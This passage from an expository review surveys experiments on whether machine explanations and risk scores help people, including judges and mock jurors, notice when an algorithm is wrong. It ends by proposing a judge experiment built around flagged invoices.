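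*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an interpretable model, such as a simple formula, is safer. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price.

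People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely, though doing so would have made them more accurate. One of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see that weight corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't.

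The researchers invented that apartment, so it has no true price. But people who saw the weights also made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Both results held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

The likely cause is that a screen full of numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. When a note pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. A transparent model can therefore help people predict its output without helping them notice when it is wrong.

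### Explanations without content

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system instead of measuring what they do with its advice. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a mock-up of a diet app and asked them to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got sentences that explained nothing, such as a request for age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account".

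On most questions, both groups with explanations reported more trust than the group without, and trust was about the same whether the explanations were empty or real. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

The study is too small to settle much. If four people choose the salad in two groups of ten, all four will be in the same group by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Choosing the salad was also not clearly a mistake, since the mother wanted to lose weight. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) found evidence against the effect. The researchers asked people to decide whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible but unfaithful explanations. Fewer people followed the machine in this group than in the group that got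 no explanation.

Other results on reported trust also conflict. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explanations raised trust whether they used rules, pictures or sentences. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations lowered reported trust in a classifier that was 97 per cent accurate and made no difference for one that was 3 per cent accurate. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software that acts on programmed beliefs and goals, found that full explanations lowered trust compared with none. It suggests that the explanations may have been too long or complex.

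People may judge a system's accuracy by how sensible its explanations look. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier and then estimate how often it was right. Those who saw explanations that made little sense to a person underestimated its accuracy, regardless of how accurate it was. People who judge this way would tend to distrust a forgery detector whose explanation highlighted a blank margin, even if the detector had correctly relied on faint compression traces there.

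Asking people whether their trust is well judged does not show whether it is. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Those who trusted a system more also tended to believe that they knew when to trust it. Rehman acknowledges that the survey did not check whether they were right.

Reported trust can even be a misleading guide to performance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with software that made people think before accepting advice, for example by delaying the explanation. This reduced overreliance, though people also rejected more right answers. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

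### When checking is easier than deciding

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort. If reading an explanation is as much work as solving the problem, many people will skip it and accept the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the problem is hard but the explanation is easy to check.

In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated machine suggested the right exit 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people found it alone. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

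In the first study, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. The highlighted path reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted only in the large mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones too. In later studies the path helped more when it was easier to check, and a coloured line was easier to follow than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being correct.

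These studies show that overreliance is not inevitable, but their explanations were unusually helpful because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, such as a path through a wall. A chart of factor scores shows no such mistake, so the chart for a false alarm may look much the same as the chart for a forgery.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) propose a general theory that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the machine's answer. They list 29 tasks from earlier studies and compare people given machine advice and explanations with both people alone and the machine alone. In 21 tasks, including one on fraud detection, people with explanations did not outperform both. In three they did, but so did people who got advice without explanations. The other five were clear successes, and according to Fok and Weld, they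 were the only ones where the explanation let people check the answer.

That perfect match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. Still, the theory explains why highlighting words in a review often doesn't help people notice errors. Knowing which words influenced the machine doesn't tell the reader whether the reviewer liked the film, and a machine can be wrong for a reason that sounds sensible. But if the question is where Einstein was born and the explanation is a sentence from a trusted biography, the reader can tell whether the machine is right by reading that sentence.

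It is seldom so easy to verify whether somebody altered an invoice. A letter from the bank can show that an explanation gives the wrong date for the account change, but it can't show that the invoice is genuine. Fok and Weld note the same limit in mazes, where an explanation may show a path that runs through a wall, but that error doesn't prove there is no other way out.

They also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, because an unfaithful explanation can still point to evidence that settles the question. This is true for someone who only has to decide about one invoice, but in a trial such an explanation may also lead opposing counsel to focus on the wrong feature.

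Fok and Weld also make a fair criticism of overreliance as a measure. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and a machine 99.999 per cent of the time, the person should accept the machine's answer when unsure. But on the rare occasion when the machine is wrong, the measure counts accepting its answer as a failure. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people rely on the machine when it is more likely to be right than they are. A judge can't tell when that is so without some idea of the detector's error rate on similar exhibits.

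### Meta-analyses and newer experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

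The outcome depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
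| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to overrule the AI. Spotting an altered scan is probably more like spotting fake reviews. In the study by Tan and colleagues, lay people called half of the genuine receipts and lists fake.

Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference to performance in this meta-analysis, but that does not prove they have no effect. The experiments differed greatly in their tasks, participants and machines, and there were too few to test whether explanations work with some kinds of AI and not others. Average overall performance would also not show a change like the one in the invented table, where people accept more mistakes but their accuracy stays the same.

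A newer meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, reaches a similar conclusion. People who got advice with explanations did better on average than people with no support, but only slightly better than people who got advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so this small benefit may be exaggerated. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself.

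Explanations written by language models have not clearly helped people notice when the machine is wrong. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with a machine's advice, and some also read a language model's analysis of the case. The analysis did not significantly change their accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, whether they read it all at once or in steps.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared neutral explanations with ones designed to be mildly or extremely persuasive. Among people who saw only the machine's prediction, 24 out of 80 were more accurate than the machine. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with both kinds of persuasive explanation. This analysis was exploratory, but it gives no reason to think that more persuasive explanations help people catch mistakes.

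*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments and reports the most favourable recent result for explanations. In one experiment, all three kinds of explanation reliably helped people recognise deceptive text. In the other, explanations hardly helped people judge the sentiment of a text, because the explanations contained little information that people weren't already using. An explanation may therefore be useful when it directs someone to evidence they would otherwise miss.

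The improvement in deception detection is an average, so it does not show that people became better at rejecting wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues cite a deception study in which people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the machine 87 per cent, and the two together 74.6 per cent. When the machine is that much more accurate, people can raise their average just by accepting more of its answers.

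Newer studies support Bansal and colleagues' main finding that explanations add little to average accuracy beyond the advice itself. They give less support to the idea that explanations generally increase overreliance. *From Text to Trust* measured overreliance directly and found no significant change, and the maze studies found a reduction under favourable conditions. The effect of empty explanations on trust is the least certain of the older results.

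### Comparing the formats

None of these experiments compared all four types of explanation (rules, saliency maps, factor scores and confidence figures) on the same wrong answers. Differences between the rows of the table may therefore come from the tasks rather than the explanations.

| Format | Measured decisions | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Not measured in these experiments | More trust |
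| Visible weights of a simple model | Large mistakes harder to correct | Slightly more confidence in the model in one experiment, no clear change when repeated |
| Factor scores or highlighted words | Usually little change in accuracy; more mistakes accepted on beer reviews, fewer on book reviews | Little change in how useful people found the AI |
| Saliency maps | Failed to make people with AI better than both alone in two image studies | Not measured separately |
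| Written reasons | No significant change in accuracy or reliance in *From Text to Trust* | More trust |
| Confidence figures | No significant effect across the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis | Not measured separately |

Some types of explanation have been tested more than others. Of the 29 tasks that Fok and Weld list, 18 used factor scores or highlighted words and seven used written reasons. Only two used saliency maps, and the list describes none of the explanations as rules. The 2025 comparison of rules, pictures and sentences measured trust, so it can't show which format helps people reject a wrong answer.

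Bansal and colleagues gave a confidence figure to everyone who got advice, so their study shows what explanations add to that figure but not what the figure contributes. A better experiment would give some people advice alone and others advice with a confidence figure, an explanation, or both. To be useful to a court, it should also include a group that is told how often the machine is wrong about similar cases.

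The machine would also have to be wrong more often. It erred in 16 to 35 per cent of the cases that Bansal and colleagues used and in 20 per cent of the mazes, compared with 69 per cent of the flags in the invented example. People may become more sceptical of a machine after catching several of its mistakes, as the readers of book reviews seem to have done. But a judge may see only one flag from a detector and never find out whether it was right.

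## How do judges and jurors respond to algorithmic evidence that comes with an explanation?

Unlike crowdworkers judging beer reviews, judges have to follow rules about what they may consider, and those rules can affect how they use an explanation. Yacoby and colleagues interviewed eight sitting US state judges about the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score for people awaiting trial. The PSA uses a defendant's age, the pending charge and seven facts about their past to estimate whether they will miss a court date or face a new arrest. A chart then turns the scores into a recommendation, from simple release to much stricter conditions.

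All eight judges already worked with the PSA and had been judges for an average of 16.4 years. In video calls of about an hour, they thought aloud while deciding an average of 4.4 invented cases based on real ones from Iowa. They first decided each case with the PSA's recommendation alone. They then saw counterfactual explanations, such as a note that one fewer missed court date would have led to a milder recommendation, and could change their decisions.

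At first, all eight judges took the hypothetical changes in the explanations for facts, even though they had read a tutorial and answered questions to check that they understood it. When an explanation mentioned one missed court date instead of two, a judge asked whether that was now the defendant's record. Some explanations listed changes that would make the recommendation milder and others that would make it stricter. A judge who thought they were all true said, "I'm at an impasse."

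The judges set the counterfactuals aside once the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed. The researchers therefore coached the last four judges with a live presentation that gave examples of how to use a counterfactual. Nearly all of these judges could then explain correctly what a counterfactual was, but they still ignored the counterfactuals when deciding cases.

The initial misreading could do harm if a judge detained someone because of a hypothetical conviction that appeared only in an explanation. In the invented invoice case, an expert might testify that the detector would not have flagged the invoice if the bank account had changed 42 days earlier. A judge could think the account did change then. The expert should first say that the recorded figure is 12 days and that 42 comes from an experiment with the software.

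### Was legal training the cause?

Yacoby and colleagues suggest that the difficulty came from legal training rather than a lack of statistical training. Law students learn to ask whether a victim would still have been hurt if the defendant had acted more carefully, which changes what the defendant did in the case at hand. The PSA's counterfactuals instead changed the defendant's past to show how the model worked, and the judges felt they were being asked about a different person. One said that if the defendant was "the same person he was to begin with", the decision would stay the same.

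This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group. Lay people or statisticians might have made the same mistake if shown the same screen, which had the milder and stricter options in side-by-side boxes.

The judges may also have been right to ignore the counterfactuals. The researchers asked the judges whether they wanted to change their decision about a defendant, and a hypothetical record adds no information about that defendant. A counterfactual could matter only by changing how much a judge trusted the score, and several judges said they gave the score little weight anyway. One claimed never to look at the recommendations in court. Another thought a counterfactual could help, and would wonder about "the underlying math" if one small change moved the recommendation several steps.

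Judges might find a counterfactual about the invoice more natural, because the parties can dispute the date of the account change, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Judges' accounts of their own reasoning are also uncertain evidence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes studies in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to use very few. In a bail experiment, a simple two-factor rule best accounted for the decisions of 75.5 per cent of participants. A judge who says an explanation made no difference may therefore be mistaken.

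Yacoby and colleagues' cases had no right answers, so the study can't show whether ignoring the explanations made the judges' decisions better or worse.

### The Public Safety Assessment in Wisconsin

A field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared a judge's decisions with whether arrestees later missed a court date, committed a new crime or committed a new violent crime. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial, in which chance determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The judge either required cash bail or released the arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

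Nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose each group contains 100 arrestees, and the same unknown number in each would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives a signature bond to 60 of those who would behave well without the PSA and to 63 with it, the PSA has spared three people unnecessary bail. The researchers can therefore measure the change in the judge's mistakes without knowing the total number of mistakes.

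The PSA did influence the judge, as these percentages, worked out from the paper's counts, show:

| PSA's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge had not seen the PSA | Cash bail when the judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge required cash bail about as often as before, but more often from the people for whom the PSA recommended it. This did not make the decisions significantly more accurate for any of the three outcomes. Following the PSA in every case would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions did.

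One judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70 per cent of cases without the PSA and in about 76 per cent with it, so only the difference of roughly six percentage points measures the PSA's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time, but that rate includes decisions that would have matched the recommendation anyway. Similarly, a judge who agrees with an anomaly flag may have reached the same conclusion from the bank records.

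The trial varied whether the judge saw the PSA, not whether an explanation accompanied it. The paper describes the same judge deciding both groups of cases, so we may learn little about other judges despite the large number of cases. The data are also interim and cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis, also found little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky.

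Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this trial and others that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, and they see no sign so far of overreliance. One study found that a risk score's influence on sentencing declined over time. These results may not carry over to forensic evidence. A bail judge can read the charge and the criminal record, form an opinion and compare it with the score. But judges can't inspect a scan for faint compression traces in the same way, so they may find it harder to disagree with a detector that reports them.

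Averages can also hide differences between judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although address was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. An explanation might help judges who can recognise useful evidence and mislead those who can't, with no visible effect on the average.

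### Mock jurors and a bullet-matching algorithm

*Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) tested an algorithm that compares the scratches a gun barrel leaves on bullets. The algorithm gives each pair of scratched surfaces a score between 0 and 1, then averages the scores for the alignment in which the bullets match best. Participants read testimony about an attempted robbery in which a bullet was the only evidence linking the defendant to the scene.

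The transcript came in twelve versions. The firearms examiner reported a match, no match or an inconclusive comparison. Half of the versions added the algorithm's result and testimony from an expert who had helped develop the algorithm. Half added pictures, and in versions with both additions, the pictures included a grid of the algorithm's scores for every pair of surfaces. The grid accurately explained part of how the algorithm reached its result, because the final score is an average of numbers in the grid.

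Of the 591 people who finished, 569 passed two attention checks. Of these, 508 (89 per cent) rated the examiner's comparison "moderately" or "extremely" reliable, the top two of seven options. Participants gave similarly high ratings for the examiner's credibility and for how scientific the comparison was. Rogers and Vanderplas detected no effect of the algorithm or the pictures on these ratings.

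That is poor evidence that the pictures had no effect, because people who already choose "extremely reliable" without a picture can't give a higher rating with one. Rogers and Vanderplas suggest adding more cross-examination about error rates, examples of wrongful convictions, or instructions from a judge. This should spread the answers out, but the results would then describe jurors who had heard a good cross-examination, and many real jurors don't hear one.

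When the examiner reported a match, 112 of 182 participants (62 per cent) voted to convict, compared with 13 of 191 after an inconclusive comparison and 10 of 196 after a finding of no match. Participants seemed to understand that a match linked the gun to the crime but did not prove who fired it. Those who heard of a match but voted to acquit estimated, on average, a 76 per cent chance that the gun was involved and a 60 per cent chance that the defendant was guilty.

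Rogers and Vanderplas worried that people would mistake the algorithm's score for a probability. They found no sign of this, because participants gave similar probabilities whether or not they had seen a score. This is somewhat reassuring for anomaly findings, where jurors might read a score of 0.92 as a 92% probability. But the bullet scores were 0.989 for a match, 0.34 for an inconclusive comparison and 0.034 for no match, so they always agreed with the examiner's testimony. A harder test would pair a misleadingly high score with weak testimony.

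Participants were less confident in their understanding of the algorithm than of the examiner's method. Of the 259 who read about both, 99 said they understood everything about the examiner's method and 65 said the same about the algorithm, but the study did not test their understanding.

The experiment also can't show whether the pictures would help jurors notice a mistake, because the algorithm always supported the examiner and no version of the story contained a false match.

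*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) compared the influence of a judge and an AI system in two online experiments, each with more than 1,700 people in Japan. Participants read about a murder and chose between prison and a suspended sentence on an eight-point scale. The judge and the AI always recommended opposite sentences, and which of them recommended prison made no significant difference to participants' choices.

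Watamura and colleagues infer that jurors may give an AI's opinion as much weight as a judge's. But participants may have ignored both, which the study could not detect because no group decided without recommendations. The first experiment excluded 948 of its 1,735 participants for failing at least one attention-check question about the story. Neither the judge nor the AI gave reasons, and a criminal sentence has no known correct answer.

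### Likelihood ratios and error rates

An expert who states a likelihood ratio relies on the audience to tell a large one from a small one. Rogers and Vanderplas describe an experiment by Brandon Garrett and colleagues (2018) in which mock jurors heard how many times more probable the similarity between two fingerprints was if the same person had left both. The number ranged from 10 to 100,000. The jurors' estimates of the chance that the defendant had left the print did not differ significantly across that range.

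How much it matters if jurors treat different likelihood ratios alike depends on the other evidence. At starting odds of 1 to 99, a ratio of 10 gives a probability of 9 per cent and a ratio of 100,000 gives 99.9 per cent. At even odds, the same ratios give 91 per cent and almost 100 per cent, so the error matters much less. In the invented invoice case, the starting probability is 1 per cent, so a jury that can't tell a ratio of 45 from one of 4,500 could make a serious mistake.

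The wording of a number also affects how people respond to it. In a 2001 study by Jonathan Koehler, which Rogers and Vanderplas also describe, people were more likely to believe that a suspect was the source of some DNA when they read the chance of a coincidental match as a probability (0.1 per cent) than as a frequency (1 in 1,000). Koehler then asked how many people in a population of 500,000 would match. Of those who had read the frequency, 60.7 per cent gave the correct answer of 500, compared with 42.1 per cent of those who had read the probability.

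Stating a frequency probably helps because it reminds people that others would match too. An expert in the invoice case should therefore say that the detector flagged 198 of 9,900 genuine invoices and only 90 altered ones. But nearly 40 per cent of Koehler's frequency group still got the sum wrong, so changing the wording won't be enough for everyone.

Judges make similar mistakes with error rates. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave US magistrate judges a problem about a barrel that broke loose while workers were hoisting it into a warehouse, and injured a passer-by. Workers secure barrels negligently 1 time in 1,000. A barrel breaks loose 90 per cent of the time if they were negligent and 1 per cent of the time if they were careful. The chance that they were negligent with this barrel is

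(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 per cent. Roughly 40 per cent of the judges chose the range that contained the right answer, 0 to 25 per cent. About as many chose 76 to 100 per cent.

The barrel problem has the same structure as the invoice example, in which an invoice flagged by a detector with a 2 per cent false-positive rate still has a 69 per cent chance of being genuine. Experience as a judge evidently doesn't make people good at this calculation, so the expert should do it for them, using more than one starting probability if the other evidence is in dispute.

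### When weak support seems to point the other way

Many forensic scientists report likelihood ratios in words. On a scale that British forensic providers published in 2009, a ratio of up to 10 is "weak or limited" support, 10 to 100 is "moderate", and a ratio above a million is "extremely strong". The invented detector's flag, with a ratio of 45, would count as moderate support, but would drop to weak support for a photographed printout sent through a messaging app, where the ratio fell to 5.

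Kristy Martire and colleagues (2013) found that an expert's description of the strength of evidence can backfire. In two experiments, students and online volunteers read about a theft trial in which an expert's evidence supported guilt to varying degrees. People who read that the evidence gave weak support for guilt tended to become less confident that the accused was guilty. This "weak evidence effect" was clearest when the strength was given in words instead of numbers. People also generally changed their beliefs much less than Bayes' rule requires.

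One possible reason is that people expect a prosecution expert to bring strong evidence and treat anything less as a failure. That can be sensible, because a juror may fairly wonder why the prosecution did not use a better test if one was available. But if the likelihood ratio already accounts for everything the expert examined, a value of 5 should raise a 1 per cent chance of alteration to about 5 per cent, not lower it.

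This mistake would help a supplier accused of forgery, while ignoring the difference between 10 and 100,000 would usually hurt the supplier. An expert could reduce both risks by stating the number, saying which explanation it supports, and giving an example of how much it should change someone's belief. The expert might say, "If you thought there was a 1 per cent chance of alteration before this test, you should now think there is a 5 per cent chance."

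Morrison and colleagues criticised an interview study of 15 people for asking a leading question. Some of the people interviewed suggested combining probabilities with the language of a "match". That might make testimony easier to follow, but jurors might remember the word "match" and forget the probability.

### Do pictures persuade?

Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) found that a picture of a brain had little or no effect on how convincing the reasoning in articles about brain research seemed to people. They repeated a 2008 experiment by David McCabe and Alan Castel ten times, with nearly 2,000 people, and combined their data with the original results. McCabe and Castel had reported that the picture made the reasoning more convincing, and many writers had taken this as a warning about brain scans in court.

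In a study by Nicholas Schweitzer and colleagues (2011), mock jurors judged a defendant's state of mind at the time of a crime. According to Rogers and Vanderplas, brain images that added no information did not change their judgments either.

These experiments don't show that saliency maps are harmless too. The brain images were mostly decoration, whereas an expert shows a saliency map because it is supposed to contain information about the exhibit. A red patch over the amount on an invoice seems to mark where the forgery is, and a juror who believes this is responding to the map's apparent meaning as well as to the presence of a picture.

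Other research suggests that even uninformative pictures can affect belief. Rogers and Vanderplas cite an experiment in which people "gave" food to animals whose names they saw on a screen. When they later saw a name, they were more likely to think they had fed the animal if a photograph appeared with it, whether or not they had. The experiment tested memory for trivial events, so it is also weak evidence about courtrooms.

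To test whether jurors respond to what a saliency map shows, researchers could give mock jurors the same flagged invoices, some of them genuine, with the detector's real maps, with maps from unrelated invoices, or with no maps. If the real and unrelated maps increased belief in forgery equally, jurors would be responding to the presence of a map rather than its content.

### Real receipts that people rejected

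Tan and colleagues asked 136 lay people to tell genuine photographs of evidence from AI-generated ones. Participants were right 64.8 per cent of the time, excluding the few "unsure" answers. The study did not give them an explanation, but their confidence and written reasons suggest how they might respond to one.

Participants' confidence was a partial guide to their accuracy, which rose from about 30 per cent when they rated their confidence at 2 out of 7 to 82 per cent when they rated it at 7. Even at the highest rating, they were wrong nearly one time in five. Accuracy didn't improve over the 20 images, perhaps because nobody told participants whether their answers were right.

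Slower answers were not more accurate either. The fastest fifth were right 72 per cent of the time and the slowest fifth 61 per cent, probably because people spent longer on the hardest images. A judge who studies a scan long and carefully may therefore still misread it.

People who rejected genuine receipts often gave specific and sensible reasons, such as creases that did not join up, paper that was not a clean rectangle, and misaligned text. They had looked closely at the image but mistook the creasing, curling and poor printing that are ordinary in real receipts for signs of forgery.

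A detector's explanation could make this mistake worse. If a saliency map highlighted a crease on a genuine receipt, it would support what many viewers already believed, and they might become more confident without becoming more accurate. Showing them a range of worn but genuine receipts first might help more than a map. Tan and colleagues recommend this kind of training but did not test it.

The study also compared people's answers with those of four language models. On 18.8 per cent of the images, people were right where most of the models were wrong, and on 10.4 per cent the models were right where most people were wrong. On another 15.2 per cent, both were wrong. People and models could in principle correct each other, but only if someone could tell which was right about each image. The participants never saw the models' answers, so the study doesn't show whether they could tell.

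All participants knew that some images were fake, and none had a case file or heard testimony. Of the 205 people who started, 69 dropped out. Tan and colleagues caution that the results are a baseline for lay people in everyday disputes, not for judges, lawyers or jurors.

### Which studies had a known answer?

| Study | Who decided | Explanation shown | What the researchers measured | Known answer? |
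|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacoby and colleagues | 8 state judges | Counterfactuals | Decisions and spoken reasons | No |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | A judge, in 1,891 cases | Not varied | Bail decisions | Yes, from arrestees' later conduct |
| Rogers and Vanderplas | 569 mock jurors | Pictures and charts | Ratings, probabilities and verdicts | No |
| Watamura and colleagues | Mock jurors in Japan | None | Sentences | No |
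| Koehler | Lay people | Different wordings of one number | Belief, and an arithmetic answer | Only for the arithmetic |
| Guthrie and colleagues | Magistrate judges | None | Estimated probability | Yes, by calculation |
| Tan and colleagues | 136 lay people | None | Real-or-fake answers and confidence | Yes |

None of these studies tested judges on an anomaly finding with a known answer. Yacoby and colleagues gave judges explanations of cases that had no right answer, and the studies that measured judges' accuracy did not vary the explanation. So these studies can't show whether an explanation would make a judge better at rejecting a mistaken finding.

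### The missing experiment

Such an experiment could use flagged invoices like those in the invented example. Researchers would collect genuine invoices, alter some, record which ones they altered, and run a detector on them all. Each judge would receive 16 flagged invoices, 5 altered and 11 genuine, the same proportion as in the invented detector's 288 flags.

For each invoice, the judge would read a short case file and state the probability that somebody had altered it. The judge would then learn of the flag and state the probability again. Six groups of judges would see different information at this second step:

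1. the flag alone;
2. the flag and a rule;
3. the flag and a saliency map;
4. the flag and a chart of factor scores;
5. the flag and a confidence figure; or
6. the flag and the detector's false-positive rate on similar genuine invoices.

The researchers would have to use the explanations as the software produced them, including those for false alarms. Choosing only clear examples would repeat the main fault of the tests that evaluated heatmaps only on correctly detected fakes.

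A suitable measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the judge's stated probability and y is 1 for an altered invoice and 0 for a genuine one. Lower scores are better. With 5 altered and 11 genuine invoices, three imaginary judges would score as follows:

| Judge's stated probability of alteration | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 31% for every invoice | 0.21 |
| 80% for every invoice | 0.45 |
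| 80% for altered invoices, 40% for genuine ones | 0.12 |

An explanation that moved judges from the first row to the second would make them more confident and less accurate. The third row shows warranted confidence. The researchers should also report results for altered and genuine invoices separately, because a supplier wrongly accused of forgery cares mainly about how judges assess genuine invoices.

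The experiment would need far more than eight judges. Suppose that judges accept half of the false flags without an explanation, and that a persuasive explanation raises this to 65 per cent. If each judge saw only one false flag, the researchers would need about 170 judges per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Showing each judge eleven false flags reduces this number, but by less than a factor of eleven, because a trusting judge will tend to accept many of them. If the correlation between one judge's answers is 0.2, each group needs about 47 judges, or about 280 in all.

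That may be feasible, since 931 federal trial judges answered the Federal Judicial Center's survey about deepfakes. But reading 16 case files takes much longer than answering a survey. The judges Yacoby and colleagues interviewed finished fewer than five cases in an hour, although thinking aloud must have slowed them down. Researchers could give each judge fewer files and recruit more judges, or start with lawyers and mock jurors.

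Showing each judge sixteen flags in a row would also be unrealistic, because judges might compare the explanations and learn to distrust some of them. The researchers could randomise the order and analyse each judge's first invoice separately. That analysis would resemble a real trial more closely but have much less power to detect a difference.

Studying admissibility requires a different experiment, in which judges decide whether to admit evidence from several detectors. Some detectors would work well on exhibits like the one in the case, and others would do no better than chance. All the judges would see a validation report for each detector, and half would also see an explanation of one flag. If the explanation made judges more willing to admit the detectors that do no better than chance, it would have distracted them from the validation results.

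Cross-examination could change the results of either test. PROBabLE Futures, a project described by Responsible AI UK, plans two mock criminal trials about AI evidence, including its explainability, from the end of 2026 into 2027. The team wants to know whether explanations that sound convincing in a laboratory still sound convincing after cross-examination. Several experts at a preparatory workshop thought that a tool's credibility would depend less on its technical sophistication than on whether lay people could understand what it did and how far to trust it. They seemed more comfortable with AI transcription, which anyone can check against the recording, than with AI that identifies an object from a witness's description.

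Two mock trials should show how lawyers attack an explanation and which answers an expert can defend, but two trials are too few to measure how often jurors accept a false finding.
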